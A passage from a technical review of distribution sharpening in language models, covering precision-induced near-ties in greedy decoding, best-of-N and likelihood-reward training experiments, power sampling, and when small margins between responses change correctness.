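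*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compares greedy decoding in bfloat16 and in FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps. It finds that between 49% and 100% of prompts gave different outputs, depending on the model and task. With TinyLlama-1.1B on 100 GSM8K problems, 59 outputs differed. At the first differing token, the median gap between the top two logits was about 0.00001, compared with 5.9 at matched steps in outputs that agreed. The rounding error inside the network was about equally large in both groups, so the size of the gap explains why some outputs changed and others didn't.

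In the same study, the gap was below 0.001 at 0.7% to 1.4% of steps. If such steps occurred independently, a 100-token response would have a 50% to 76% chance of containing at least one. These figures probably overstate how common true gaps below 0.001 are, because Du and colleagues measured the gaps with 16-bit logits. Two logits near 20 can be up to 0.125 apart and still round to the same bfloat16 number. However, even a gap of 0.125 corresponds to a token-level margin of only 0.13.

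None of these studies measures γ_margin, the margin between whole responses. They follow greedy decoding, which need not produce the most probable response, and they do not compare the best continuations after the two leading tokens. Still, Du and colleagues' measurements make small margins between whole responses plausible.

Such an estimate is feasible when responses are short or highly predictable. A response cannot be more likely than any of its beginnings, so a search for all responses with probability at least p only has to extend beginnings with probability at least p. There are at most 1/p of these at each length. For responses of up to 100 tokens and p = 0.001, the search therefore needs at most 100,000 next-token calculations. If it finds at least two responses, the two most likely ones give the exact margin, unless they are tied. The search becomes impractical when the most likely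 response has a probability of only 10^−20.

Rounding makes the margin uncertain for long responses. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) reports significant variation between runs in token probabilities that are not close to 0 or 1. If a response contained 50 such tokens, each with an independent error of 0.01 in its log-probability, the error in the total would typically be 0.07. A margin of 0.01 would then be too small to measure reliably, and the server's load could change which response counts as the argmax.

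### The original sharpening experiments

Huang and colleagues tested likelihood as a score, using models from 2024 or earlier. The seven main models were four from Microsoft's Phi family, Llama3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5. The tasks were GSM8K, MATH, ProntoQA and college-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They used up to 256 questions per task and drew 50 responses of at most 512 tokens to each question. They tested an eighth model, fine-tuned for the arithmetic puzzle Game of 24, only on that game.

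Choosing the most likely of the 50 responses beat greedy decoding in just over half of the main pairings of model and task. Every model improved on at least one task, and every task had at least one model that improved. Dividing the log-probability by the response's length generally gave larger gains, as did taking a majority vote over final answers. Dividing by length reduces the bias towards short responses that hurt GPT-3.5 on GSM8K.

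In most cases, both accuracy and log-likelihood levelled off at an N of about 10 or 20. The method therefore needs little compute, but the plateau does not show that 20 draws usually include the argmax response. If the log-probabilities of sampled responses are normally distributed, the best of 10 draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 20 is 1.87 above, and the best of 50 is 2.25 above. The curve therefore flattens even if the argmax response is far too rare to appear in any of the batches.

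Huang and colleagues also tried SFT-Sharpening on four pairings that had done well in the first experiment. With N = 50, they compared single draws from the trained model with greedy decoding from the base model.

| Model and task | Relative gain in accuracy | Gain in average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Phi3.5-Mini, MATH | 19.24% | 48.33 |
| Phi3.5-Mini, ProntoQA | 12.46% | 5.64 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 8.88% | 5.71 |
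| Phi3.5-Mini, GSM8K | 1.82% | 1.49 |

The figures are averages over three training runs, using the best checkpoint from each, so they are probably somewhat optimistic. On MATH, Phi3.5-Mini also gained more as the batches used to produce its training data grew from 10 to 25 to 50. But the trained model did not fully match best-of-50 selection from the base model.

Near-ties had little to do with these results, since the gains in log-likelihood were much larger than the gain from resolving a near-tie. On MATH, the trained Phi model's responses had an average log-probability 48 higher than those from greedy decoding, whereas choosing the leading response over the runner-up in the running example gains 0.01.

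These experiments test whether likelihood is a useful score and whether fine-tuning can reproduce some of the benefit of best-of-N. They do not measure γ_margin or include RLHF-Sharpening, the method whose guarantee depends on γ_margin.

### Training on the model's own likelihood

Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) came closer to testing that method in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*. They used reinforcement learning with log π_base as the reward and no KL penalty, which corresponds to RLHF-Sharpening with β = 0. For comparison, they trained the same models with a task reward for correct final answers. The table shows the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which scored 58.3% before training.

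| Training | Stopped early | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood reward | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Likelihood reward, fixed length | 63.1% | 60.0% |
| Task reward | 66.8% | 66.9% |

With the likelihood reward, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. In the detailed training curves, which are for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell and responses became shorter. The collapse was therefore caused by the choice of reward rather than by a failure to optimise it.

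The cause was that likelihood favors short responses, sometimes by many orders of magnitude. A 200-token solution whose tokens each have probability 0.8 has a total probability of about 4 × 10^−20. A bare answer of five tokens, each with probability 0.1, has a total probability of 10^−5, so it is more than 10^14 times as likely. A base model can therefore have a very large margin because its argmax response omits the working.

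In the fixed-length version, the model keeps generating past its end-of-response marker up to a set limit, and the reward counts all the tokens. This removes the advantage of stopping early and prevents most of the collapse. The results are strong evidence against using unadjusted likelihood as a training target in mathematics, at least for models of this size. They are weaker evidence against other self-rewards, such as likelihood divided by length.

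Mittal and colleagues also trained models towards the power distribution and saw similar instability at high exponents. The collapse is weak evidence on whether the number of draws must grow as 1/γ², because accuracy fell for a different reason. In practice, trying to optimise the reward precisely enough to separate near-ties may harm the model well before the optimisation becomes difficult.

### Sampling from sharpened distributions

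Methods that sharpen only when generating a response have had more success, perhaps because they stay further from the argmax response. *Reasoning with Sampling* reported results on a par with reinforcement learning by sampling from the power distribution. Its sampler uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which repeatedly rewrites part of a response and accepts or rejects each change according to its effect on the probability. Other researchers then tried to make this sampling faster. *Power-SMC* (2026) builds up many responses in parallel instead. It matched or exceeded the MCMC sampler in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and ran 7 to 40 times faster.

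Other results are less encouraging. Mittal and colleagues found that power sampling with an exponent of 4 raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 58.3% to 65.8%. But power sampling with an exponent of 1, which should leave the base model unchanged, scored 47.7%, so the baseline and power-sampling scores may not be comparable. On harder competition problems with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, power sampling did worse than ordinary sampling.

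*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) also reports disappointing results for power sampling on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. With Qwen3-4B-Base, power sampling solved 13.75% of the 2025 problems and greedy decoding solved 13.33%. On the 2022 to 2024 problems, power sampling solved 10.00% and greedy decoding 11.11%. Compared with standard sampling, power sampling raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4% and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. The 2025 set has only 30 problems, so small differences in accuracy mean little, but the increase in unusable responses is harder to dismiss. The sampler may have caused part of that increase, given Talwar and colleagues' findings about existing samplers.

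Research on these samplers also suggests where near-ties occur. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) find that the power distribution differs from the base model mainly at a small number of clustered positions where the next token is very uncertain. They save computation by concentrating the rewriting there. If most other tokens are nearly certain, the closest competitors to the argmax response probably branch off at these positions. Some of these branches solve the problem in a different way, while others differ only in wording.

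### When a near-tie matters

If the two most likely responses are paraphrases, returning the runner-up instead of the argmax response makes no difference to the user, though it can count as a success only under approximate sharpening. But when nearly tied responses give different answers, the choice between them can determine whether the response is correct.

Du and colleagues' comparison of number formats shows both cases. On HumanEval's programming problems, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote identical text in both formats only 26.2% of the time, but the two programs had the same test outcome for 97.6% of problems. The outcome differed for only 4 of the roughly 121 problems where the text differed. On GSM8K, its answers to 19 of 100 problems changed between right and wrong. Digits were eight times as common among the changed tokens as among tokens overall, and changing a digit in a calculation usually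 changes its meaning. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which was much more accurate on GSM8K, only 2% of problems changed between right and wrong.

Such a change matters a great deal to a user who needs the answer to one problem, but it barely affects average accuracy. Of the 19 GSM8K problems, bfloat16 alone was right on 9 and FP16 alone on 10. FP16 rounds more finely, so it should follow the model's true ranking of tokens more closely. If a slight lead in probability were good evidence of correctness, FP16 should have been right clearly more often. The sample is small, but it suggests that choosing the more likely token in a near-tie is not much better than choosing at random.

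A large margin between whole responses can also be misleading. Suppose a model writes the correct answer, 42, in 1,000 different ways with probability 0.0006 each, and a wrong answer, 41, in one way with probability 0.001. All other responses are less likely than these. The most likely response gives 41 and has a margin of 0.67, even though 60% of the model's responses give 42. Sharpening would make this model worse, while a majority vote would nearly always return 42. For tasks with a definite final answer, the margin between answers is therefore more useful than the margin between responses.
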